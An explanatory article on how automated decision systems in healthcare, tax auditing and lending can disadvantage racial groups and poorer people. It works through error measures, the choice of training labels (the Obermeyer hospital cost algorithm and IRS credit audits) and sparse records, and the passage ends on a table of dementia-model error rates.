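# Race, poverty and bias in automated decision systems

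## How scores become decisions, and how race and socioeconomic status are measured

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or flag that an official or firm acts on. Banks use these systems to judge loan applications, hospitals to find patients who need extra care, welfare offices to pick claims for a fraud check, police forces to plan patrols, and employers to sort job applications. All of these systems make mistakes, which often harm some racial groups more than others, and poorer people more than richer people.

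*Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) traces worry about bias in automated decisions to the "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s, though few people paid attention until machine learning spread in the 2010s. Much of the research since then is about race, and less is about socioeconomic status (SES), meaning a person's position in income, wealth, education, occupation and housing.

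The effects of race and socioeconomic status are hard to separate. Where a racial group is poorer on average, a system that serves poor people badly will also serve that group badly, even if nothing in the system responds to race itself. A remedy aimed only at income would then narrow the racial gap but leave any part of it that has another cause.

Ahmad and colleagues call a system biased if any widely accepted fairness measure shows a difference between groups. By that standard almost every system in use is biased, because groups almost never come out exactly equal on every measure, and some measures conflict with one another. Naming the group, the measure and the size of the gap is more informative, but it requires some understanding of how a system gets from a person's records to a decision.

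### From a medical record to a decision

For *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained four models at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to predict which patients would develop dementia in the following year. A clinic might use one of these models for a 79-year-old patient.

The software turns five years of her medical record into a long row of numbers. For each year, it counts how often each category of diagnosis or procedure appears. It also includes her age, her sex and five yes-or-no markers, one per year, that show whether she went the whole year without a visit.

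The researchers have already fitted the model to earlier patients whose outcomes they know. A model's label is the recorded outcome it is trained to predict, which can differ from the outcome that matters. In the smaller of the two Mayo cohorts (3,041 people), a committee made each diagnosis using detailed cognitive assessments. In the larger cohort (19,572 people), the label was the first dementia code in the patient's records. Dementia often goes undetected in ordinary care, so some people labeled "no dementia" in the larger cohort probably had it.

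The model calculates a risk score, say 50%, from the patient's row of numbers. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system acts, and that choice may depend as much on the number of available appointments as on medical considerations. If the clinic flags everyone who scores 50% or more, her doctor sees a flag and can either order memory tests or decide that she seems fine and do nothing further.

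In *Testing discrimination in practice*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that "automated" systems rarely operate without human judgement, and that a decision is usually a series of smaller ones. Hiring, for example, involves sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, and software may handle only one of those steps. The software's error rate therefore doesn't measure the error rate of the whole process.

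### Counting the errors

Suppose the clinic scores 100 patients, all from one group, and waits a year. The figures are invented.

| Risk score | Patients | Developed dementia | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 3% | 66 | 2 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Twenty of the 100 people develop dementia, so the base rate (the share of the group for whom the predicted outcome is true) is 20%. With the threshold at 50%, the system flags 24 people, 16 correctly and 8 wrongly, and misses 4. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 20%, the system flags 34 people, 18 correctly and 16 wrongly, and misses 2. The usual measures of error are calculated from these counts.

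| Measure | What it counts | Threshold 50% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, among all who stay free of dementia | 8 of 80 = 10% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| False negative rate | People missed, among all who develop dementia | 4 of 20 = 20% | 2 of 20 = 10% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, among all flagged | 8 of 24 = 33% | 16 of 34 = 47% |
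| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, among the whole group | 8 of 100 = 8% | 16 of 100 = 16% |
| Balanced error rate | Plain average of the false positive and false negative rates | 15% | 15% |

At the higher threshold, three of the measures have the same numerator, the eight people wrongly flagged, but different denominators. This is why a critic can report that a third of the flags are wrong, the vendor can report that the system wrongly flags 8 patients in 100, and both are telling the truth. Some studies give precision, the share of flags that are right (here 67%), instead of the false discovery rate. The two always add up to 100%.

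The balanced error rate, which Liu, Garg and colleagues use as their main measure, conveniently combines both types of mistake into one number, but it can hide changes in each. In the example, it stays at 15% while the number of people wrongly flagged doubles and the number missed halves. Because only 20 patients develop dementia and 80 do not, each missed patient also raises the rate four times as much as each false alarm. That weighting may be reasonable for a memory test, where a false alarm takes up an afternoon and causes some worry, but it is harder to defend where a false alarm stops someone's benefits.

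Calibration concerns the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. The scores in the first table are calibrated because they match how often patients develop dementia. Nine of the ten patients with a score of 90% develop it, as do half of those with a score of 50% and a fifth of those with a score of 20%. Calibration across groups requires that a given score correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. Calibration does not guarantee that the scores are useful. A model that gave all 100 patients a score of 20% would be perfectly calibrated for this group but useless to the clinic.

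Statistical parity requires the system to flag, or select, every group at the same rate, regardless of outcomes, so choosing people by lottery would satisfy it on average. The only figure it uses from this group is the 24% flagged (or 34% at the lower threshold).

None of these measures is enough to determine whether a system is fair, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn against treating a pass on any one test as proof that it is.

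### Errors, refusals and harm

People who call a system unfair to a group may have quite different complaints in mind.

One is that the system is wrong more often for that group. A fraud model might wrongly flag a larger share of honest claimants in poor districts than in rich ones. Comparing false positive rates, false negative rates or balanced error rates will reveal this.

A system can also withhold more from a group without making any errors. A lending model that predicted every default correctly would still turn down a larger share of applicants from a group with less steady incomes. Its error rates would be zero for every group, but a test of statistical parity would show a gap in approval rates. Whether that gap is unjust depends on what caused the difference in incomes and on what one thinks a lender owes its applicants.

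The remaining complaint is that every measure in the table above gives the same error equal weight, however much it harms the people affected. Suppose a welfare office wrongly suspends payments to two families for six weeks. One lives on its savings, and the other falls behind on the rent and loses its home.

Medical researchers have mostly studied how often errors occur. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies, 435 of which used measures that compare groups. Of those 435 studies, 346 compared how well the model performed for each group, 134 compared how often each group received the positive prediction, and some did both. Neither approach measures how much an error harms the person it affects.

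### How race gets recorded

Comparing groups requires a record of who belongs to each one. For race, the best source is usually the person's own answer. American surveys ask people to state their race and ask separately about Hispanic origin, so Hispanic people may be of any race, as the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) explains. Some published figures for Black people include those who are Hispanic and others exclude them, which makes small differences between sources hard to interpret.

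Self-reported race is a social category. The review *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) notes that researchers do not always make this clear, and that readers may then mistake a racial difference in the data for a biological one.

Official records are patchier. A hospital or court file may hold what the person said, what a clerk or police officer assumed from looking at them, or nothing at all. In the larger Mayo cohort, information on Hispanic background is missing for 10% of the patients with dementia and 12% of those without. The categories also tend to be crude. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), a review of 17 studies, found that 12 considered race or ethnicity, most often as White or Black, or as Black or non-Black. Even complete records do not help much if a group is very small. The smaller Mayo cohort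 includes six Black participants out of 3,041, too few to estimate error rates for Black patients.

When people have not been asked their race, analysts estimate it. A common American method uses surname and address. Census data show what share of people with a given surname belong to each racial group, and what share of each group lives in a given neighbourhood. The analyst multiplies the two figures for each group and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and the share of the country's Black population living in the neighbourhood is four times the share of its White population living there, the method gives an 80% chance that a resident with that surname is Black.

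The errors in such estimates are unlikely to be random. This method will tend to classify a Black family in a wealthy, mostly White suburb as White, so the people it classifies as Black will probably be poorer than Black people in general. Some of the effect of living in a poor area can then be mistaken for an effect of race.

Names cause a similar problem in experiments. In a study that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Employers may have reacted to the race or to the social class that the names suggested. Bertrand and Mullainathan offered evidence against the class explanation, but the debate has continued.

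Racial categories also differ between countries, and several European governments record nationality or country of birth instead of race. Ahmad and colleagues caution that American findings may not hold elsewhere, because accent, dialect or income may be what matters there.

### How socioeconomic status gets measured

SES has no single agreed measure, and the choice can change who counts as poor.

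Income is the most familiar measure of socioeconomic status, but the US government publishes two poverty rates based on different definitions of it. The official measure compares a family's pre-tax cash income with a threshold, which was about $32,970 for a family of four in 2025. Officials derived the threshold from food costs in the early 1960s and have since updated it for inflation. It is the same in Manhattan and rural Mississippi. The supplemental measure counts tax credits and noncash benefits such as food assistance, subtracts medical and work expenses, and adjusts for local housing costs. For 2025 the official rate was 10.2% and the supplemental rate 13.1%, according to the Congressional Research Service.

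Wealth, meaning assets minus debts, is a better indicator of whether a household could survive a wrongly stopped payment. But it is harder to observe, and the standard American figures come from a survey that the Federal Reserve runs only every three years. Education is easy to ask about and changes little after early adulthood, but two people with the same degree can have very different finances.

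Many databases contain no direct measure of socioeconomic status, so researchers use a substitute, such as insurance type. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* (2026) reports on models that predict low blood sodium from South Korean insurance claims. The claims database has no direct socioeconomic indicator, so the researchers used enrolment in Medical Aid, the programme for people on low incomes. This separates the poorest people from everyone else but doesn't show socioeconomic differences among the rest.

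A person's address can be used to look up the Area Deprivation Index (ADI) of their neighbourhood, a measure of socioeconomic deprivation. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* (2023) describes the index as a combination of 17 census indicators of income, education, employment and housing for each block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. It ranks block groups nationally from 0 to 100, with 100 the most deprived. Everyone in a block group gets the same rank, whatever their own circumstances.

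The ADI also has a technical flaw because its compilers do not put the indicators on a common scale before adding them. A home value in the hundreds of thousands of dollars therefore outweighs an unemployment rate of a few per cent. The index nominally gives most weight to poverty, income and education, but Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, showed that the published version is little more than a weighted average of income and home values. When Petterson rebuilt the index without a common scale, its correlation with the published version was above 0.9999. With a common scale, the correlation was only 0.72. Because the ADI depends so heavily on home values, it is likely to overlook poor people in expensive cities.

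The HOUSES index, short for housing-based socioeconomic status, rates the individual home, so two neighbours can get different scores. It combines the home's value, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which researchers can look up in public property-tax records. Because the index measures only housing, a retired person with a large house and a small pension will get a misleadingly high score.

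The choice of measure greatly changed how many people counted as low-SES in the smaller Mayo cohort, where Liu, Garg and colleagues applied several measures to the same 3,041 people. The low-SES group included 21% of them under HOUSES, 4% under the national ADI, and 25% under a version of the ADI that ranks areas only against others in Minnesota. Under the national version, only 35 patients with dementia were low-SES. The researchers set aside a random 30% of the cohort for testing, which would include about ten of those patients, far too few for a reliable false negative rate.

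### Why tests for bias so often leave SES out

Of the clinical studies that Liu, Ning and colleagues reviewed, 55.9% examined race or ethnicity, 51.6% sex or gender, and 30.2% age. Socioeconomic status was the next most often examined.

SES data are missing mainly because hospitals, courts and employers collect what they need for their own work, and a doctor can treat a patient without knowing the family's savings. To add SES afterwards, a researcher needs addresses, permission to use them, and property or census records to match. HOUSES was not available for the larger Mayo cohort. Reliance on public datasets makes the gap worse. Two thirds of the 467 studies used only public datasets, so they could test only for attributes that someone else had chosen to record and release. Companies also have less incentive to look for bias by SES than by race, since American discrimination law covers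 race far more fully than poverty.

If researchers find that a model errs more often for Black patients but have not measured SES, they cannot tell how much of that gap would also appear between poor and rich patients of the same race.

### How far race and SES overlap in the United States

The overlap between race and socioeconomic status is large, but its size depends heavily on whether status is measured by income or wealth. Median household income in 2025 was $91,930 for White households and $59,980 for Black households, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1, according to census data reported in *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026). *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter* (DeSilver, 2026) gives median wealth of $332,100 for White households and $36,800 for Black households, a ratio of about 9 to 1. Hispanic households fall in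 between on both measures, with a median income of $73,260 and median wealth of $79,600.

Race and poverty overlap only partly. According to UC Davis' *How do race and Hispanic origin relate to poverty?* (2025), 18.4% of Black Americans were officially poor in 2024, compared with 7.6% of non-Hispanic White Americans, and neither rate changed significantly in 2025. A system that penalised only the officially poor would therefore leave more than four in five Black Americans unaffected. But an analyst who compares Black and White applicants with equal incomes and attributes any remaining gap to race alone has probably ignored much of the difference in their wealth.

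## When the model is trained to predict the wrong outcome

For the larger Mayo cohort, Liu, Garg and colleagues had no committee to diagnose dementia, so they trained their models to predict a diagnosis code instead. Developers often make this kind of substitution. When nobody has recorded what they want to predict, such as how ill a person is or how much tax someone owes, they use a record that seems close to it. If that record understates the truth more for one group than for another, the model will disadvantage that group, even if it predicts the record accurately and its inputs include neither race nor income.

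### How the choice of label creates a gap

Suppose a health insurer wants to give extra nursing support to the patients who need it most. Its database records the bill for every visit but has no measure of need. Sicker people usually run up bigger bills, so the developers train a model to predict what each patient's care will cost next year. The insurer then offers a nurse to everyone whose predicted cost reaches a threshold.

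Now suppose patients in one group receive $1,000 of care a year for each chronic illness, while patients in another receive only $700, perhaps because they live further from a clinic or cannot take time off work. An accurate model gives a patient with five illnesses a score of $5,000 in the first group and $3,500 in the second. If the insurer offers a nurse to patients who score $5,000 or more, a patient in the first group qualifies with five illnesses, but a patient in the second does not qualify even with seven, because reaching $5,000 would take 7.1. At any threshold, patients in the second group need 1.43 times as many illnesses as patients in the first, because 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43.

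Predicting cost more accurately would not help, since a perfect prediction would reproduce the full shortfall of 30 cents on the dollar. A calibration test on cost would not reveal the problem, because people who score $5,000 do cost $5,000, whichever group they belong to. Detecting the gap requires comparing the scores with a different record that is closer to actual need.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

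*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison for a commercial system that American hospitals and insurers were already using. The industry estimates that systems of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Hospitals use the scores to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments.

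Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial system, but this team had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital. The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in 2013–2015, all of them insured. Each patient's score came from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, medications and costs. The developers had left race out and trained the model to predict total medical spending.

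The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

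The scores were roughly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only cost, the outcome the developers had chosen, would therefore have passed the system.

Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, however, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, a difference that total spending does not show. Black patients also had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

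Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many people this affected. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, and repeated the swap until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which is the study's best-known result. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year in question, which no model has in advance, so the increase is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

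The retraining experiment gives a more practical idea of what changing the label can do. The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data, using the same inputs but a different label for each, and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs among the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions among the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
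|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The model became modestly less accurate at finding expensive patients but identified more of the illness. All three labels seem defensible. Cost was the industry's usual choice, and saving money is one aim of these programmes. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and that they increase spending on some other kinds of care, so total cost is a doubtful target even for a hospital trying to save money.

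Doctors had a chance to correct the scores. The hospital sent them information about every patient above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolment. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection of patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement made almost no difference to it. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised it to 29.2%.

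The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This result is encouraging, but the test used past data, and the collaborators were still working on a version for hospitals when they published.

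### Did poverty or race lower the spending?

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two routes by which Black patients might receive less care for the same illness.

Poverty is one possible explanation for Black patients' lower health care spending. Insurance does not pay for a bus to the clinic, an afternoon off work or childcare, and poorer patients may know less about when to seek care. Because Black Americans are poorer on average, these obstacles would lower their spending even if hospitals treated everyone alike.

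Race can also affect the care patients receive, apart from their income. Doctors may discriminate against Black patients or judge their pain differently, and Black patients may have less trust in a medical system that has mistreated Black people. The best evidence the researchers cite is a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Because the assignment was random, differences in patients' incomes are unlikely to explain the result.

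The hospital study does not establish how much each route contributes. It rules out lack of insurance as the explanation, since everyone in the sample was insured, and it shows that a spending gap of $1,144 a year remains among patients with the same specific illnesses. But it did not compare Black and White patients of equal income or wealth, and the case for each route rests on other research. The study measured a racial gap and traced it to a label, which is a narrower finding than the one it is sometimes cited as proving, that an algorithm discriminated by race independently of class.

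*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (Ou, He and colleagues, 2026) uses national survey data on about 20,000 adults in each of 2009 and 2016. It estimates how much of the gap in medical spending between racial groups would remain if the groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status (income, education and employment), insurance, health behaviours or health. Socioeconomic status and health accounted for most of the differences. Insurance also mattered, especially for Hispanic people, while smoking and exercise hardly mattered. Part of the gap remained, most clearly in comparisons with White people.

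So both routes are plausible, and poverty probably accounts for much of the gap. The remainder does not measure discrimination, because the survey analysis left out wealth, which differs between Black and White households far more than income does. The analysis may also understate poverty's role, because it adjusted for family poverty before dividing up the gap, which had already removed some of poverty's effect.

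For a hospital choosing a label, the cause of the spending gap may matter less than it seems. A cost label understates the needs of anyone who receives too little care for their illness, including poor White patients, and a health label should help them too. The cause matters more for a policy meant to close the gap, since free transport would not stop a doctor from underestimating a patient's pain.

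### Tax audits and the choice of what to look for

Medical cost is one example of a record that is convenient to train on. Employers may train hiring software on supervisors' ratings, and police forces may train models on arrests, which depend on where officers have looked for crime. The best-measured case outside medicine comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. The team included researchers from the IRS and the Treasury. Because the IRS does not record race, they extended the surname-and-address method, using first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

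They then calculated the audit gap in two ways that err in opposite directions. The first divides each return between the groups, so a return whose filer has a 70% probability of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. This overstates the gap if Black people with distinctively Black names, or in mostly Black neighbourhoods, are audited more than other Black people for another reason, such as lower income.

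The researchers checked that the errors ran in these directions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates, 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The IRS audited about 0.5% of all returns. As a ratio, the gap means that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

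### The tax credit for low earners

Much of the gap involves the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. It was worth up to $6,143 in 2014 for a family with three or more children, and about a fifth of taxpayers claimed it. The credit is "refundable", which means that if it exceeds the tax a family owes, the government pays the family the difference.

The IRS audited 1.45% of people who claimed the earned income tax credit and 0.31% of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but in the study's main calculation, that difference accounts for only 20% to 21% of the racial gap in audit rates. Another 70% to 73% comes from Black claimants being audited more often than other claimants, though alternative calculations put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Black claimants were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.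 Fortune (2024) reported that Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims and faced 43% of the audits of the credit.

Income does not fully explain the racial gap in audit rates. Black taxpayers were audited at higher rates throughout the income distribution, and the gap among claimants remained after adjusting for income, marital status, number of dependents and how they prepared their returns. The gap was largest among unmarried men claiming dependents, with an audit rate more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

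Deliberate selection by race is a very unlikely explanation, because software picks most of these audits and race is not among its inputs. The main selection program used rules and risk scores to look for people who had claimed refundable credits they were not entitled to. The IRS chose to target that outcome, but it could have looked for unpaid tax of every kind.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the alternatives on 71,878 returns that the IRS had audited at random between 2010 and 2014. Unlike ordinary audit records, random audits reveal errors by people the software would never have picked. For each goal, the researchers ranked the EITC returns twice, once by the true amount and once by the amount a model predicted, and simulated auditing the top 1.45% of each ranking.

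| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most overclaimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most unpaid tax of any kind, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the model is trained to predict total unpaid tax. The biggest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits mostly involve children who do not meet the rules, an error found in about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. The researchers suspect that the rules contribute to this difference. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, and an adult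 who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even while helping to support that child.

The label explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points instead of about 2. Prediction errors probably account for some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is a child's parent, and the father's details were missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% of those on other claimants' returns.

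### Dollars or the chance of an error?

The study is often summarised as showing that the IRS targeted likely errors when it should have targeted large ones. The January 2023 version (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gave this some support by listing efforts to minimise the "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct, among the policies that tend to raise Black taxpayers' audit rate.

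The 2024 version is more careful. It compares models trained to predict whether an audit would find an error of at least $100 with models trained to predict the number of dollars. Predicting the chance of an error worked against Black taxpayers when the target was total unpaid tax, but it narrowed the gap when the target was overclaimed credits, which the IRS was pursuing. The type of error therefore matters much more here than whether the model predicts its size or its likelihood.

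*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes another flaw in the no-change rate. Most EITC audits are done by post. If a taxpayer does not reply, the IRS usually disallows the claim and counts the audit as having found an error. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. Some taxpayers may not reply because their claim was false, and others because they have moved. Recording both as errors makes the audits look more accurate than they are, and GAO warned that it could steer future audits towards people who do not reply.

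### Was the tax label wrong?

In the hospital case, almost everyone can agree that cost was a poor substitute for health, because the programme existed to help sick people. The tax case is more open to argument. Stopping improper payments is a legitimate aim, and the government estimates that about a quarter of EITC spending is paid in error. EITC audits are also cheap, costing the IRS about $23 for a typical return and about $370 for one with substantial business income.

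Elzayn and colleagues reply that the extra unpaid tax found by the more expensive audits exceeds their extra cost. The returns their models selected contained an average of $10,164 in unpaid tax when the goal was total unpaid tax, and $5,952 when the goal was overclaimed credits. They also note that Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other errors. Their argument on revenue seems stronger, although they are comparing simulations with a confidential system, and the IRS would need more skilled auditors or fewer audits to make the change. Someone who thinks a wrongly paid benefit is worse than an equal amount of evaded tax could still defend predicting overclaimed credits, but would also have to defend the racial effect.

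### The tax authority's response

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial research supported the main finding, and stressed that the IRS does not consider race when it chooses returns to audit. In September, Werfel (2023) told Congress that internal work had validated the general findings. He said the IRS would sharply reduce mail audits of refundable credits and had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

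IRS officials also partly blame the audit gap on dishonest tax preparers who serve poor and minority neighbourhoods. According to agency figures in the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), Black taxpayers made up 26% of the EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all EITC claimants. The subcommittee could not verify that preparers had contributed to the gap, and these figures suggest that they cannot explain much of it. Even if the IRS audited only these preparers' customers and chose among them at random, it would audit Black claimants at about 1.4 times the rate of others, but the measured ratio is at least 2.9.

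The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed the changes in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS had cut EITC audits significantly, introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots. One pilot, which began in August 2024, uses machine learning to find doubtful business expenses on returns that claim refundable credits, partly to test whether more complex audits would raise more money and narrow the racial gap. But the IRS had not set measurable goals for reducing that gap, and it considered its analysis of the new model too preliminary to report. It agreed to define measures and monitor the results each year.

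Fewer EITC audits will shrink the overall gap in percentage points even if the software keeps selecting Black claimants three times as often as others. That ratio will change only if the selection method changes, and looking for hidden business income takes experienced staff. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following workforce reductions, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS has since lost thousands of employees, including auditors, and that its audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025. Hood's *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (September 2026) reported that audits still fell overwhelmingly on people at the two ends of the income scale.

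## Missing and sparse records: why predictions are often worse for poorer people

A model trained on the right outcome can still do worse for some people because it has less information about them. Poverty can leave gaps in people's records. A parent who cannot take time off work may bring a child with asthma to the emergency department during a bad attack but skip the check-up where a doctor would have noted how severe the asthma usually is. Someone who pays in cash and borrows from relatives may repay every debt without anyone reporting it to a credit bureau, a company that compiles people's borrowing histories. Existing records can also be less reliable, for example when a patient sees a different doctor at every visit.

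### Why a model pulls thin records towards the average

A predictive model in effect compares each person with earlier people whose records looked similar. Suppose two children have equally severe asthma. The first child's record lists the severity, a smoker at home and eight clinic visits, so it resembles the records of a small set of earlier children, most of whom later had a serious attack. The second child's record shows one visit and a blank where the severity should be. Hundreds of earlier children had records like that, and most were only mildly ill. The second child's score ends up close to the average because nothing in the record sets that child apart.

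A simple formula describes this pull:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group mean

The signal is what the record suggests about the person, and the group mean is the average for the people the model compares them with. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the record, which is the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. Blattner and Nelson (2021) use a version of this formula with several signals in *How Costly is Noise?* to describe how a mortgage lender judges applicants.

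Suppose two loan applicants are equally creditworthy, each one unit above the group mean of zero, and both records happen to show this correctly. The first has a long credit history (w = 0.8) and the second has a short one (w = 0.4). The lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least 0.5.

| Applicant | Calculation | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 | 0.8 | Approve |
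| Short history | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.4 | Refuse |

The applicant with the short history would need a signal of 1.25 to get the loan, twice the 0.625 the other applicant needs. A lender without prejudice could still refuse the loan, because 0.4 is its best guess from the information it has.

The pull toward the mean can also help an applicant. If both applicants were one unit below the mean, the estimate would be −0.8 for the one with the long history and −0.4 for the one with the short history. A lenient lender with a cutoff of −0.5 would approve only the second. Sparse records therefore do most harm to good applicants when a lender is strict, and to very sick patients when a clinic flags only high scores.

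A lower group mean widens the gap between the two estimates. If the model can tell that both applicants come from a group whose average is half a unit lower, the estimate for the applicant with the long history drops by 0.1, to 0.7, and the estimate for the applicant with the short history drops by 0.3, to 0.1. The second drop is larger because the model relies more on the group average when a person's record is thin.

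### Children with asthma

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (Razzano, 2026) reviewed 17 American studies of low-income patients, several of which found that models performed unequally across socioeconomic or racial groups. The study most relevant to missing records covered children with persistent asthma at a Mayo Clinic practice. Researchers took two existing models that predicted whether a child would have a serious asthma attack (an "exacerbation") within a year, and compared the models' errors for children in the lowest quarter of the HOUSES index with their errors for the other children.

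One model's balanced error rate was 53% for the poorer children and 39% for the others, a ratio of 1.35. The other model's ratio was 1.25. Most of the difference came from missed cases. The first model identified 38% of the exacerbations among the poorer children and 59% among the others.

The researchers also looked for gaps in the records. Among the children used to train the models, asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorer group and 24% of the others. These children had records with the severity entry left blank, though Razzano's review describes them as children with missing records. Smoking exposure was missing for 73% of the poorer group and 38% of the others. Routine check-ups were missing about equally often in both groups.

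This evidence is thin because the test set had 113 children, and only 15 of them were in the low-SES group. Eight of those 15 had an exacerbation, and the first model caught three. If it had caught five, the ratio of 1.35 would have fallen to about 1.03.

The link between missing entries and errors is also indirect. Severity was not one of the first model's five inputs, which included earlier exacerbations and medication, so blank severity entries cannot have caused its mistakes. They may still be a sign of patchier care and record-keeping in general. Since only about 60% of the children were non-Hispanic White, some of the gap by housing could be a racial gap. The study was too small to compare poorer and richer children of the same race.

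Not every model in Razzano's review did worse for disadvantaged groups. One used health records at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, to predict which patients were short of food or money or had unstable housing. It was only moderately accurate, but it performed similarly across racial and ethnic groups. The patients all had at least two chronic conditions, so they probably had fuller records than most people. The study compared patients by race and ethnicity, so it provides little evidence about whether the model performed differently by income.

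### Dementia in two nearly all-White cohorts

The Mayo dementia study was far larger, with cohorts of about 3,000 and 20,000 people. At least 96% of each cohort was White, so a gap between its poorer and richer patients can't simply reflect a racial gap.

Liu and colleagues trained four common types of model on each cohort. The table shows balanced error rates, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. It uses HOUSES for the smaller cohort and the Minnesota version of the ADI for the larger one.

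| Model | Smaller cohort, low SES | Smaller cohort, high SES | Larger cohort, low SES | Larger cohort, high SES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 31.8% | 29.4% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| Logistic regression | 39.7% | 35.8% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Support vector machine | 47.2% | 45.6% | 35.5% | 33.8% |
| Naïve Bayes | 46.2% | 39.3% | 34.1% | 36.3% |

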